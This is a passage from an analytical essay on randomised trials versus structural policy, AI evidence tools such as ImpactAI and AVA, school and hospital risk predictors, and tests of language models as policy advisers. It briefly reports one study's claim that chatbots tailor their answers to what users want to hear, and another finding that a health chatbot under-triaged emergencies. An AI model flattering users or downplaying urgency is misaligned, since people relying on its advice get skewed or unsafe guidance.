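*Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), by the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, focuses on what a trial proves. Random assignment makes the estimated average effect correct on average over many repetitions, but a researcher usually runs the trial once. If a loan scheme raises one person's income by $1,000 and does nothing for 99 others, the true average gain is $10. A trial that offers loans to a random half of them will estimate a gain of $20 if that person is in the half with loans and zero otherwise, so its estimate is always wrong even though the method is unbiased.

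Their other main point is that a trial shows a programme worked for the people in it, but applying the result elsewhere requires some knowledge of why it worked. The same is true of other methods, so this is a reason to be careful with trials, not a reason to prefer something else. It does weaken the assumption that a trial from another country gives a council firm evidence while a good theory of its own housing market gives it none.

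Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer, who shared a Nobel prize for their experimental work on poverty, argue in *The influence of randomized controlled trials on development economics research and on development policy* (2016) that trials have changed policy both by identifying programmes worth expanding and by correcting general beliefs. For example, many aid workers thought people would value bednets and medicines more if they paid for them. In trials, even small fees sharply reduced the number of people who took these products, which strengthened the case for giving them away.

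Kremer and colleagues, in *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?* (2021), studied the early grants of a USAID fund that backed new ideas and often paid to test them. They estimated at least $17 of social benefit for each dollar spent, counting the benefits of only a few successful projects against the cost of all the early grants. This is a strong result for a portfolio of experiments, but it can't show how the same money would have done in institutional reform, because the fund mostly didn't finance such reform.

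The trial reported in *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) is better evidence against the charge that experimenters avoid institutions. The researchers worked with the government of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh as it introduced smartcards that used fingerprints to identify people owed wages or pensions. The government introduced the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. Workers on a public employment scheme got their wages faster and lost less to corruption in the subdistricts that received the cards first.

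The reform was structural because it changed how a state pays its citizens. The researchers could measure it well because the government agreed to introduce it in a random order. Few studies have that kind of help. According to the Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), 14.1% of the trials in economists' main registry involve a government. Even with a government's help, researchers could not randomise a national constitution or exchange rate.

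### The growth calculation

The most ambitious criticism of trials is that they study interventions whose benefits are too small. Lant Pritchett, a development economist, argues that large falls in poverty have come from national economic growth and that no set of targeted programmes has produced similar falls. Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead made this argument to donors in *Growth and the case against randomista development* (2020). They predicted that about four person-years of research would find ways to promote growth that do substantially more good than GiveWell's top charities.

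Their argument depends on multiplying a very large benefit by a small probability. Suppose a country of 50 million people has an average income of $2,000, and growth per person rises from 2% a year to 5%. After ten years the average income is $3,258 instead of $2,438. The $820 difference comes to $41 billion across the country in that year alone, and the benefit continues for as long as average income stays above what it would have been at 2% growth.

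Pritchett, Sen and colleagues (2016) made this kind of estimate for real countries in *Trillions Gained and Lost*. They compared output after each sudden change in growth with what it would probably have been without the change, and converted the difference into a present value, which counts later gains for less. The 20 largest accelerations were worth about $30 trillion in total, an average of $1.5 trillion each.

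Suppose a donor spends $100 million on economic research and advice, hoping to cause one such acceleration. The table shows how likely success must be for the grant to be worthwhile. All the numbers except the $1.5 trillion are invented, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| The grant only has to recover its cost | 1 in 15,000 |
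| It has to match a targeted programme that yields $10 of benefit per dollar | 1 in 1,500 |
| A dollar of growth does a tenth as much good, because much of it goes to people who are better off | 1 in 150 |
| The grant brings the acceleration forward by one year instead of causing it (with a discount rate of 5%) | 1 in 7 |

Growth is enormously valuable in all four rows, but the case for the grant ranges from almost irresistible to rather doubtful, depending on what we assume the money changes. Reforms usually have many supporters, and a government that takes advice in a crisis might have made much the same reforms a year later without it.

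Nobody has a good estimate of that chance because, as with Karnofsky's historical grants, a list of successes leaves out the failures. The $1.5 trillion is an average of the 20 largest cases, so a typical acceleration is worth less. Advice can also do damage, and Pritchett and colleagues put the losses from the 20 largest slowdowns at about $35 trillion, more than the gains from the 20 largest accelerations. A grant with a one in 200 chance of starting an acceleration and the same chance of starting an equally large slowdown has an expected value of about zero.

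The calculation is a good argument against ignoring growth just because no trial has tested it. With a benefit this large, a 1% chance would be enough in three of the four rows, and it isn't obvious that the chance is lower than that. But the calculation doesn't justify choosing growth over a proven programme without further work, because the answer depends almost entirely on that chance, which somebody has to guess. As with the wide priors for reform discussed earlier, an honest adviser would show the guess and the point at which its recommendation changes.

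### Changing people or changing systems

Behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein (2022) argue in *The i-frame and the s-frame* that they and their colleagues put too much effort into helping individuals make better choices within existing rules (the "i-frame") and too little into changing the rules (the "s-frame"). For example, a reminder to save more for retirement is an i-frame intervention, while a compulsory pension contribution is an s-frame one.

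They claim that i-frame fixes have mostly had small effects. They also claim that such fixes can weaken support for larger changes, which suits companies that would lose from regulation. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint and so directed attention to what consumers could do about climate change.

Experiments give the second claim some support. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* that people were less likely to back a carbon tax if they could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect went away when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve. An adviser that lists a cheap nudge beside a tax might influence its readers in the same way, but it could avoid this by stating how much each would achieve.

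Several commentaries published with the article argued that it separates the two frames too sharply. They argued that governments need to know how individuals behave to design a tax or a pension rule that works, and that a small improvement can be worth having if it costs almost nothing. Some also doubted that nudges displace reform in practice, since governments may reject a tax for reasons unrelated to nudging. These replies are persuasive about what governments should do, but they answer the complaint about research less well, because researchers can accept that both kinds of policy matter and still mostly test the kind that fits in a letter or on a website.

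Ease of measurement probably explains part of this. A researcher can send two versions of a letter to randomly chosen groups within a week, and Leight found that about half of recent development papers in behavioural economics were trials, twice the share in the literature as a whole. But nudges are also cheap and uncontroversial, so politicians might have favoured them even if their effects had been hard to measure.

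### How AI tools choose their evidence

Several organisations have built AI advisers that draw on impact evaluations. The World Bank's ImpactAI, for example, answers questions such as which approaches have improved girls' school attendance. The World Bank (2024) said it intended the tool to help decision-makers allocate $220 billion of annual aid more effectively.

*ImpactAI* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that first identifies the intervention, outcome and region in a question. It searches its database for papers with matching words or meanings, then filters and reorders them using recorded details such as sector and country. It converts the results to a common scale and calculates an average effect. A language model then writes an answer using only the retrieved papers, with a link to each. If the search finds too little, the system is designed to report this rather than extrapolate.

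The most important selection of evidence happens before anyone asks ImpactAI a question. Its database consists of randomised trials, more than 15,000 according to the World Bank. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that trials came first because many people consider them the gold standard, and that other designs and more qualitative research will be added later. It also says that staff assess quality partly by citation counts and place of publication, and that the tool covers only studies in English.

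A rule that admits only trials excludes much of the best evidence on structural policies. Researchers typically study such policies with quasi-experimental methods, as in the hundreds of studies of Chinese environmental regulation. Even if the language model had no bias against structural policies, a ministry that asked ImpactAI how to reduce air pollution could learn a lot about cleaner cookstoves and very little about emission limits.

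The common scale introduces another difficulty. The World Bank explains that ImpactAI converts each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly

(average with the programme − average without it) / standard deviation

This lets users compare a trial that measured income with one that measured test scores, but it describes the effect on a typical participant and leaves out how many people a policy reaches. Suppose tutoring raises test scores by 0.30 standard deviations for 1,000 pupils, while a new curriculum raises them by 0.03 for a million. Tutoring has ten times the effect per pupil, but when the effect is multiplied by the number of pupils, the curriculum's total is 100 times larger. The World Bank lists a programme's geographic scale with each estimate, so users could take reach into account, but it does not list the programme's cost.

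ImpactAI's answer when evidence is missing is sensible for a narrow question, since someone who asks about a particular land reform should learn that the database has no trials of it. An open question is harder, because the search may find plenty of trials and nothing would then prompt the tool to report a gap. The World Bank's website illustrates the tool with demonstration data on child nutrition, which list 31 studies of cash transfers, food transfers, nutrition education, micronutrients, water and sanitation, and home food production. An agency can deliver all six to households or villages. It would be useful for a reader to see how often researchers have tested each one, but no row would show zero studies for food prices or trade policy.

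Researchers could easily test whether this affects the advice by asking ImpactAI the same open questions with and without a prompt to consider policies that have no trials. Outsiders would have trouble publishing the result, because the World Bank's *Terms and Conditions* (2026) forbid users from making public statements about the tool's performance without written approval. The terms do warn that the tool's coverage is partial.

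Other tools draw on a wider range of studies. 3ie has been developing DevChat, which uses its whole database, including quasi-experimental studies. Its developers recognise that a chatbot has to decide which studies to emphasise, and think it should show its criteria and any disagreements instead of declaring a winner. If there is no study from South Asia, for instance, DevChat is meant to report that and offer studies from other regions. To avoid concluding too much from one study, it also relies on systematic reviews, which are scarcest for government, transport and energy.

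3ie (2026) reports that the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean requires every evidence assessment to start with 3ie's database. That is reasonable, but if a team consulted nothing else, the gaps in the database would affect its lending.

The World Bank has a second tool, AVA, that is not limited to evaluations. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of more than 4,000 of the Bank's reports, which discuss taxes, trade and institutions as well as programmes. Before AVA answers, a checking model estimates how much of the draft the reports support and how far the sources agree. If either score is too low, AVA declines to answer, explains why and suggests another question.

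AVA declined between 40% and 70% of questions when its library held about 50 reports, and fewer than 10% after the library grew to more than 4,000 in July 2025. People also asked it structural questions, and about a fifth of queries concerned the economy and governance. The fall in refusals shows that AVA found something relevant to cite more often, but it doesn't show that the advice was good. Reports by a development bank also reflect the bank's point of view. Because AVA checks for agreement, it may be more likely to decline a question about a disputed reform than one about an uncontroversial programme, although Karnatak and colleagues do not report refusals by topic.

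Comparing these tools suggests that a designer's choice of document library can affect an adviser's recommendations more than the choice of language model. The same model could recommend cookstoves when drawing on a database of trials, and emission limits when drawing on policy reports. A wider library also lets in weaker studies and more opinion, which the adviser then has to assess.

### What researchers study next

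AI may also influence which studies researchers carry out in future. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered an approximately 5% narrower range of topics, and the scientists who did it engaged with one another's work 22% less.

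The researchers measured the range of topics by using a language model to map papers by content, then comparing how widely samples of papers with and without AI were spread. They suggest that AI draws scientists to areas that already have plenty of data. In the game with hidden gems, a moderately good early find similarly discouraged players from exploring.

The study can't establish that AI caused the narrowing, because scientists in data-rich fields may have adopted AI sooner. It also covers physics, biology and similar subjects, mostly before chatbots became common. A 5% difference is small compared with the gap between health and transport, so if the same narrowing happened in policy research, it would add a little to a large existing imbalance.

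AI could also help reduce that imbalance. Engelbert and colleagues recommend studying policies that are hard to randomise with cheaper methods, such as using satellite images and existing government records, and AI makes both easier to process. So far, economists have more often tested AI than used it in this way. The Center for Global Development found that trials of interventions involving AI are on course to make up one in five newly registered trials in 2026, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. More than half of these trials are about education, labour or individual behaviour, and only 10.7% involve a government, a smaller share than for trials in general.

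## Prediction and optimisation systems in use

Many schools, universities and hospitals already use risk predictors and optimisers, which are AI advisers that work from administrative records and consult no research. Each system predicts or tries to improve an explicit number, so it is fairly easy to see what the number leaves out, and sometimes possible to check whether using the system did any good.

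### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

By 2015, about half of American public schools had an early-warning system, which estimates how likely each pupil is to drop out so that staff can help those most at risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied the system that Wisconsin launched in 2012. It used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate risk.

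The labels sorted pupils well. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk ones. But among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, the underlying scores were around 0.35 for White pupils and closer to 0.6 for non-White pupils. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached the White pupils first.

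Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped anyone by comparing pupils just either side of a fixed cut-off. These pupils are almost identical except that only those on one side are labelled high risk, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off is probably due to the label. Among 1,888 pupils near the line between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6.

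A real gain of 5 points would be impressive, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are consistent with no effect. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into effective help. In an earlier federal trial in 73 schools, a warning system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

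### Flagging schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about roughly 160,000 pupils, and another only on facts about their schools and districts, such as the average maths score and local income. They tested both on 40,000 other pupils. Of the 11% that the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time. The figure was 68% for the model that used only school and district data.

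The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference hardly matters when deciding whom to help. Suppose tutoring adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for any pupil whose chance is well below 95%. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade. Tutoring 11% of a grade, or 7,150 pupils, would produce about 360 more graduates whichever list the state used.

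This argument depends on tutoring working equally well for the pupils on both lists. If tutoring instead prevented one in eight failures to graduate, the full model's list would produce about 350 more graduates and the school-based list about 290. The school-based list could also come out ahead, because its pupils had better attendance and test scores and might need only a little help. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied between groups of pupils, but their estimates were too noisy to rule out such variation.

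Information about schools predicts graduation so well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a place like New York City. A school-based list also misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the pupils in the test had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not in the list's high-risk group.

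However, the school-based list points to remedies that an individual score cannot, such as smaller classes and better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts, and their graduation rates are close to 70%. Raising those rates to the state average of 90% would add roughly 430 graduates a year, more than tutoring 7,150 pupils would in the example above.

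Nobody has shown how to raise a school's graduation rate by 20 points, though, and Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding any intervention, structural or not, that reliably works. Their study is therefore better evidence about how to design the predictor than about what Wisconsin should fund. Data on individuals nearly always makes a predictor a little more accurate, so a designer judged on accuracy has a reason to produce individual scores even where a list of schools would be enough.

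### Eleven universities and one success

Universities use similar alerts. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports on a randomised trial of a programme built around them, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), at 11 American public universities. More than 10,000 students took part, all from low-income families or the first in their family to go to university. Half received the usual advice. The other half also had a dedicated adviser, who helped them plan their degrees and contacted them when an alert showed that they were going off course. Most of these advisers started with no more than 150 students.

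After six years, 70% of each group had graduated. The share who had graduated or were still enrolled was 76% with the programme and 77% without it. Arnold Ventures' *Long-Term Follow-Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial*, a summary by one of the funders, concludes that the trial was well conducted and its findings valid.

Georgia State University, which led the project, was the exception. Its graduation rate was 68% with the programme and 61% without. More students also persisted, but that difference could be due to chance. With 11 universities in the trial, the probability of at least one graduation result this strong would be roughly 18% even if the programme had no effect anywhere. But there were good reasons to expect a larger effect at Georgia State. It ran the programme for six years, while the others stopped after three, and it had better alerts. Its MAAPS advisers were their students'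 only advisers. At eight of the other universities, students also kept an adviser in their own department, and some were unsure what the second one was for.

The trial could also have missed a structural benefit. Staff at the University of Texas at Austin learned from it how hard some of their degree plans were to follow, so the university produced clear degree maps in the same format for every subject. It then worked with the state legislature on a law that requires Texas institutions to recommend at least one sequence of courses for each undergraduate degree. Students in both groups of the trial could use the new maps, so any benefit would have raised graduation in both and left the difference between them unchanged. Rossman and colleagues describe such reforms but do not estimate their effects.

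### How much did the human advisers contribute?

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) used logs from Georgia State to look for signs that advisers relied on information no algorithm had. It paired students with nearly identical administrative records and repeatedly swapped the advisers' recorded actions within each pair. Swapping should make no systematic difference if the records explain any link between an action and later grades or enrolment.

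Five of the 20 kinds of action on the advisers' list passed this test, and they made up 67% of the actions advisers took. The advisers' notes suggest that they knew about students' personal circumstances. One student had a health condition and needed classes close together to avoid long walks. Another was at university mainly because of pressure from a parent, so the adviser looked for courses that might inspire them.

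Among the actions the test could detect, 67% is an upper estimate of how often the advisers used such knowledge well. An action can pass the test because it affected grades, or because of which students asked for it. For example, students who ask for help with next term's timetable probably already intend to come back. Three of the five actions were followed by worse results, most likely because advisers took them when a student was in trouble.

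Schechtman and colleagues could not separate the advisers' effect from the algorithm's, because the historical risk scores were unavailable. The original trial can't separate them either, because advisers for Georgia State's control group also used data to decide whom to contact, only less intensively. The gain of 7 points therefore comes from more attentive advising as a package, and it doesn't show what the alerts would achieve without enough people to act on them. The university had already cut the number of students per adviser from 700 to 300, and MAAPS reduced it to about 150.

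### When more places beat better predictions

A university with a little more money could hire another adviser or improve its predictions. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two. If the benefits of help follow a bell curve and places are scarce, the ratio of the gain from slightly more places to the gain from slightly better prediction is roughly

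γ / α

Here α is the share of people who can get help, and γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit. If γ is 0.3 and α is 0.05, the ratio γ/α is 6, so raising the share by one percentage point does about six times as much good as raising the correlation by 0.01.

Suppose a university has 10,000 students, and advising raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The university gives its advising places to the students with the highest predicted benefit, and the correlation between predicted and actual benefit is 0.3. The table shows the effect of adding 100 places, and how accurate the predictions would have to become to achieve the same effect without them.

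| Students who already have a place | Extra graduates from 100 more places | Correlation needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.4 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.32 |

In the first row, the predictor would have to explain about 20% of the variation in benefit instead of 9%. In the last, a small improvement would be enough. (Places are worth even more here than the simple ratio suggests, because advising helps most students, so even a badly chosen student is likely to gain.)

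The better option depends on cost. If improving the predictor costs a tenth as much as 100 places, it could be the right choice even in the first row. Perdomo assumes that the planner knows these costs and that the help is rarely harmful, so the result doesn't apply to interventions such as invasive medical tests, where good predictions also protect people who should not have them. The model also assumes that the predictor estimates how much each person would benefit, which is harder than estimating who is at risk.

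*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) builds on the Wisconsin study. It reaches the related conclusion that allocating help generally does not require accurate predictions unless the budget is large and inequality is low.

Neither result shows that structural reform is better, because adding advising places is still a targeted intervention. But both show how a narrow objective can hide a better option. A team asked to improve a predictor's accuracy will measure accuracy, so its results won't show whether hiring another adviser would have done more good.

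### Knowing who will fail but not why

Even a perfect prediction of which students will drop out may not show how to help them. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, by Liu, Barocas and colleagues, models this with students who may need tutoring because they lack the necessary maths, or financial aid because their jobs leave them no time to study.

Suppose a college has 1,600 students, and each will return next year only if they have both enough maths and enough money. A quarter lack the maths and a quarter lack the money, independently of each other. So 900 will return, 300 lack only maths, 300 lack only money and 100 lack both. The college can offer tutoring and wants to know who should get it.

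| What the college knows | Accuracy in predicting who returns | Students tutored | Students who return as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly who will leave | 100% | 700 | 300 |
| Who lacks maths | 81% | 400 | 300 |
| Who lacks maths but has enough money | 75% | 300 | 300 |

The least accurate predictor in the table is the most useful, because it picks out exactly the students whom tutoring will keep enrolled. With a perfect forecast of who will leave, the college tutors 400 students for whom tutoring makes no difference. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a general class of such models, predicting the outcome gives the best choice of action only where a single action is decisive. For instance, if every student who left did so for lack of money, the college would need only the forecast.

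The model assumes that the college already knows how each cause affects the outcome. In practice, this may be the hardest part to find out, whereas a dropout score is easy to produce from existing records. But a college that measures causes can also notice when many students share one. If 400 students cannot afford to stay, the college might consider lowering fees as well as giving 400 separate grants. A list of 700 names with risk scores gives it no reason to consider lower fees.

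Some systems recommend actions instead of predicting outcomes, but they only have an effect if people follow the advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu et al.) cites a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers could use a tool that recommended the job programme with the highest estimated benefit for each client. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool.

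### Medical cost in place of medical need

A predictor can also have the wrong target. The best-known case is the use of medical costs as a proxy for medical need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used system that helps American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The system predicted costs accurately, but hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients.

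The researchers calculated that choosing equally sick patients regardless of race would raise the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the system's manufacturer to change what it predicted, from cost alone to a combination of cost and health. In a national set of about 3.7 million patients, Black patients originally had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new target reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

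Better measurement corrected most of this error, and the correction was fairly easy because the missing information was already in the patients' records. It is therefore weak evidence about cases where nobody has a usable measure, such as the effect of a new zoning code on people who might otherwise have become homeless. The new target also shares a weakness with the old one, since a patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnoses. And it only changes who gets the available places. The system has no way to recommend making it easier to see a doctor, which would be a different intervention.

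### Choosing from a fixed list

An optimiser can recommend structural measures if its designers include them. In 2020 and 2021, the XPRIZE Foundation and the technology company Cognizant ran a contest for systems to recommend government responses to the Covid-19 pandemic. *From Prediction to Prescription* (Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues, 2021) describes the work that led to the contest. The researchers trained a model to predict infections from past cases and restrictions. A second program generated many strategies, tested them on the model and kept those that best combined few infections with light restrictions. Early results suggested that restrictions on workplaces and schools mattered most.

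The contest used 12 policy measures, including school closures, travel restrictions, contact tracing and mask rules. It took them from an index in which researchers at Oxford University recorded each country's policies day by day. A system could recommend closing schools but not improving their ventilation, because the index didn't record ventilation.

Most of the 12 measures are structural, since they change the rules for everyone, so this optimiser had no built-in bias towards targeted help. Its options depended on which policies had been recorded in a comparable form across many countries. Even a perfect objective would not have helped, because the optimiser lacked an action, whereas the theorem about unnamed attributes concerns outcomes missing from an objective. To add ventilation, the designers would have needed records of which governments had required it and when, so that the model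 could estimate its effect.

### Could ChatGPT Health hide gaps in care?

Unlike the systems described so far, which advise institutions, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, advises individuals, using their medical records and health-app data. Barnhart (2026), in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, argues that it may hide gaps in American health care by appearing to fill them. It can explain a test result at midnight to someone who lives far from a doctor, but it doesn't make insurance cheaper or add clinics. If politicians come to see it as an adequate substitute, they may put off spending on insurance and clinics.

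Some of the premises are well documented. More than 150 rural American hospitals have closed or stopped admitting inpatients since 2010. OpenAI has reported that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours. Barnhart also cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. But Barnhart classes the political effect as an anticipated risk, meaning that nobody has yet shown that it happens. The opposite is also possible. OpenAI's figures on night-time and rural use drew attention to poor access, and a chatbot that keeps telling people to see a doctor may make them more aware that they can't see one.

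Barnhart proposes judging such tools by whether they reduce unmet need and improve access, not by how much people use them. A trial could do part of this by offering the tool to a random half of a group of uninsured adults, then comparing how many in each half delay treatment, skip medicines or reach hospital too late. It would show whether the tool helps or harms the people who use it, but it could not detect a loss of political support for clinics, because that would affect both halves equally, as the degree maps in Texas did.

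Researchers could test the political claim with a survey experiment like the one on nudges and carbon taxes. They would describe ChatGPT Health to a random half of participants, then ask everyone whether they would pay more tax for a rural clinic. Support might be lower among those who had read about the tool, but stated opinions are only weak evidence of what a legislature will do. Researchers would also need several years of county records on use of the tool, health budgets and clinic openings. They would have to check whether use of the tool rose before or after local services declined, since people may turn to a chatbot because their hospital has closed.

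The clearest sign of a hidden gap would be a difference between what people report and what happens to them. If fewer people in a county reported trouble getting care, but late diagnoses and missed treatments stayed as common, the tool would probably be making the problem harder to see. If late diagnoses and missed treatments also fell, the tool would be filling at least part of the gap.

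## Direct tests of language models as policy advisers

Researchers have tested language models as policy advisers by asking them to recommend measures in their own words, choose between fixed options, or divide a budget. When models could list as many measures as they liked, they usually included structural ones. When they had to choose or divide a budget, their priorities varied between tests, favouring immediate safety in one and the long term in another. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025. None of the tests varied how measurable an intervention was while keeping the intervention the same.

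### Timid advice on the environment

Hamish van der Ven, who studies sustainable business at the University of British Columbia, and colleagues questioned four chatbots about nine environmental problems. The chatbots were ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude-Instant and Claude 2, all released by July 2023. Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* reports that the newer ones were as biased as the older ones. According to EHN's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, they consistently proposed incremental solutions over radical change. They stressed what governments should do and said little about businesses, investors or social justice. People who accept such answers uncritically may end up reinforcing ineffective policies, warns van der Ven, in *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*

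But incremental advice can still be structural. For example, a slightly higher carbon tax is a small change that affects everybody's prices, while free insulation for every poor household would be an ambitious but targeted programme. The chatbots proposed modest changes to government policy, so the study is better evidence of a preference for small changes than of a preference for targeted help.

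*Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes in language models, suggests that the chatbots' failure to mention investors may indicate a bias towards holding individuals responsible instead of companies or systems. That doesn't follow if the same chatbots assigned most of the responsibility to governments.

Earth Hero, an environmental group, later repeated the exercise informally with newer chatbots. *Are AI Chatbots Biased on Climate?* reports that they all recommended measures such as renewable energy, energy efficiency, electric transport and carbon capture. Earth Hero considered these answers incremental because none directly addressed the need to nearly halve emissions by 2030. But replacing a country's power stations is a large change, so whether the answers count as incremental depends a good deal on who classifies them.

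Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, review a study in which GPT-4 wrote from the viewpoint of under-represented groups. The model's answers often left out colonial history and the systemic causes of people's vulnerability to climate change. According to the review, researchers often fail to report their prompts and model versions, which makes it hard to tell whether a later result differs because the models have changed.

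### Preventing accidents and assigning blame

Language models gave much more structural advice on road safety. In *Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models*, Oguz (2025) gave 144 accident scenarios to ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The scenarios differed in the driver's age, gender and risky behaviour, the severity of the injury, the purpose of the journey and the country's safety record. Each model answered three questions in turn: how to prevent such accidents, who was primarily responsible, and how much responsibility lay at each level of the road system.

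Nearly 90% of the prevention suggestions concerned the wider system, not just the individual driver. When asked who was responsible, the models usually named a single party. They blamed the driver in every case of personal driving, but blamed the company in 69% of cases involving delivery drivers. The driver's age and gender made no such difference.

Oguz concludes that the models have no consistent principles and match their answers to what they think the user wants to hear, but the results could also have other explanations. A safety engineer could recommend a crash barrier and also hold a speeding driver responsible, because preventing an accident and assigning blame for it are different tasks. It is also reasonable to consider the company's responsibility only when the driver is at work, because no employer is involved in a trip to see friends.

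The risk remains if an agency chooses remedies by asking a model who was at fault. After a road accident, it might pay for driver training, even though the same model would have suggested a safer junction if asked about prevention. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) also found that models' explanations depend on the setting. The models it tested tended to attribute success at work and in education to effort, and larger models relied more on personal causes than smaller ones.

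### Reforming social security in China

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, compared policy recommendations from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with those of human researchers. They took ten papers from a leading Chinese journal on social security, removed the recommendations, and asked each model to propose policies based on the rest. Three experts then ranked the three sets of recommendations for each paper without knowing the source of each set.

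DeepSeek-R1 came first for nine of the ten papers, and the human researchers came first for the other. GPT-4o came last for nine papers. For a paper on delivery riders, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a new legal status between employee and self-employed worker, with platforms deducting social security contributions automatically. Its plan would eventually separate social security from employment, in stages. The plan also included figures, such as fines of two to three times the unpaid contributions for companies that evaded the rules.

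GPT-4o's advice was closer to what we would expect if AI advisers favoured easily measured interventions, although it had few numbers. For a paper on disabled older people, GPT-4o suggested wider subsidies, more community care and a campaign to promote respect for parents. The human researchers proposed paid leave for carers and a care system designed around the whole family. Ke and colleagues call GPT-4o's approach "symptom-focused".

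The experts' comments make DeepSeek-R1's success harder to reconcile with a measurability bias. The experts rated its proposals higher than the human ones for systematic design and innovation, but lower for short-term results, ease of implementation, and control of cost and risk. A model biased towards quick, countable results would probably have the opposite strengths.

DeepSeek-R1's figures don't change this, because they mostly describe the policy rather than its effects. A fine of twice the unpaid contributions is precise, but it doesn't show how many more riders would have a pension. The figures may still have impressed the experts, who often listed clear quantitative objectives as an advantage. If quantification fixation affected the experts' rankings, it helped the more structural proposals.

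The comparison with human researchers may also have been uneven, because the team disguised the authorship by using DeepSeek-R1 to condense the human recommendations into bullet points. People checked that the meaning was unchanged, but shortening an argument can remove the detail that makes it convincing. Ke and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-4o partly because its training better suited it to Chinese conditions. Unlike GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 also works through a problem before answering. Many newer models do the same, so DeepSeek-R1 may be a better guide than GPT-4o to current advice.

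### Four options for a homelessness charity

Free answers show which policies a model suggests, but a council with a fixed budget cannot fund most ideas. Le Coz and colleagues' test of homelessness policy, which the car park example came from, made models choose between policies. It has 170 scenarios, with 40 each for Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana and Macau, and 10 not tied to any city. In each one, a charity has four policies to choose from.

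Two experts from each of three cities ranked the options in ten local scenarios, and experts also ranked the options in the ten general scenarios. The table compares their top choices with those of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Random choices would match the experts' 25% of the time.

| Scenarios | GPT-4.1 agreed with experts | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
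| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% |
| Not tied to a city | 20%, 40% and 60% with three experts | 33% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with the local experts about as often as they agreed with each other, or more often. In South Bend, the two experts chose the same policy in only two of ten scenarios. Disagreement with one expert therefore doesn't show that the model was wrong, including when GPT-4.1 preferred the car park to the conversion grants that a South Bend expert chose.

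Le Coz and colleagues labelled each policy with the human capabilities it would restore, using a list by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. When GPT-4.1 and the experts disagreed, GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protected life, bodily health and physical safety, while the experts more often chose policies that helped people plan their own lives or belong to a community.

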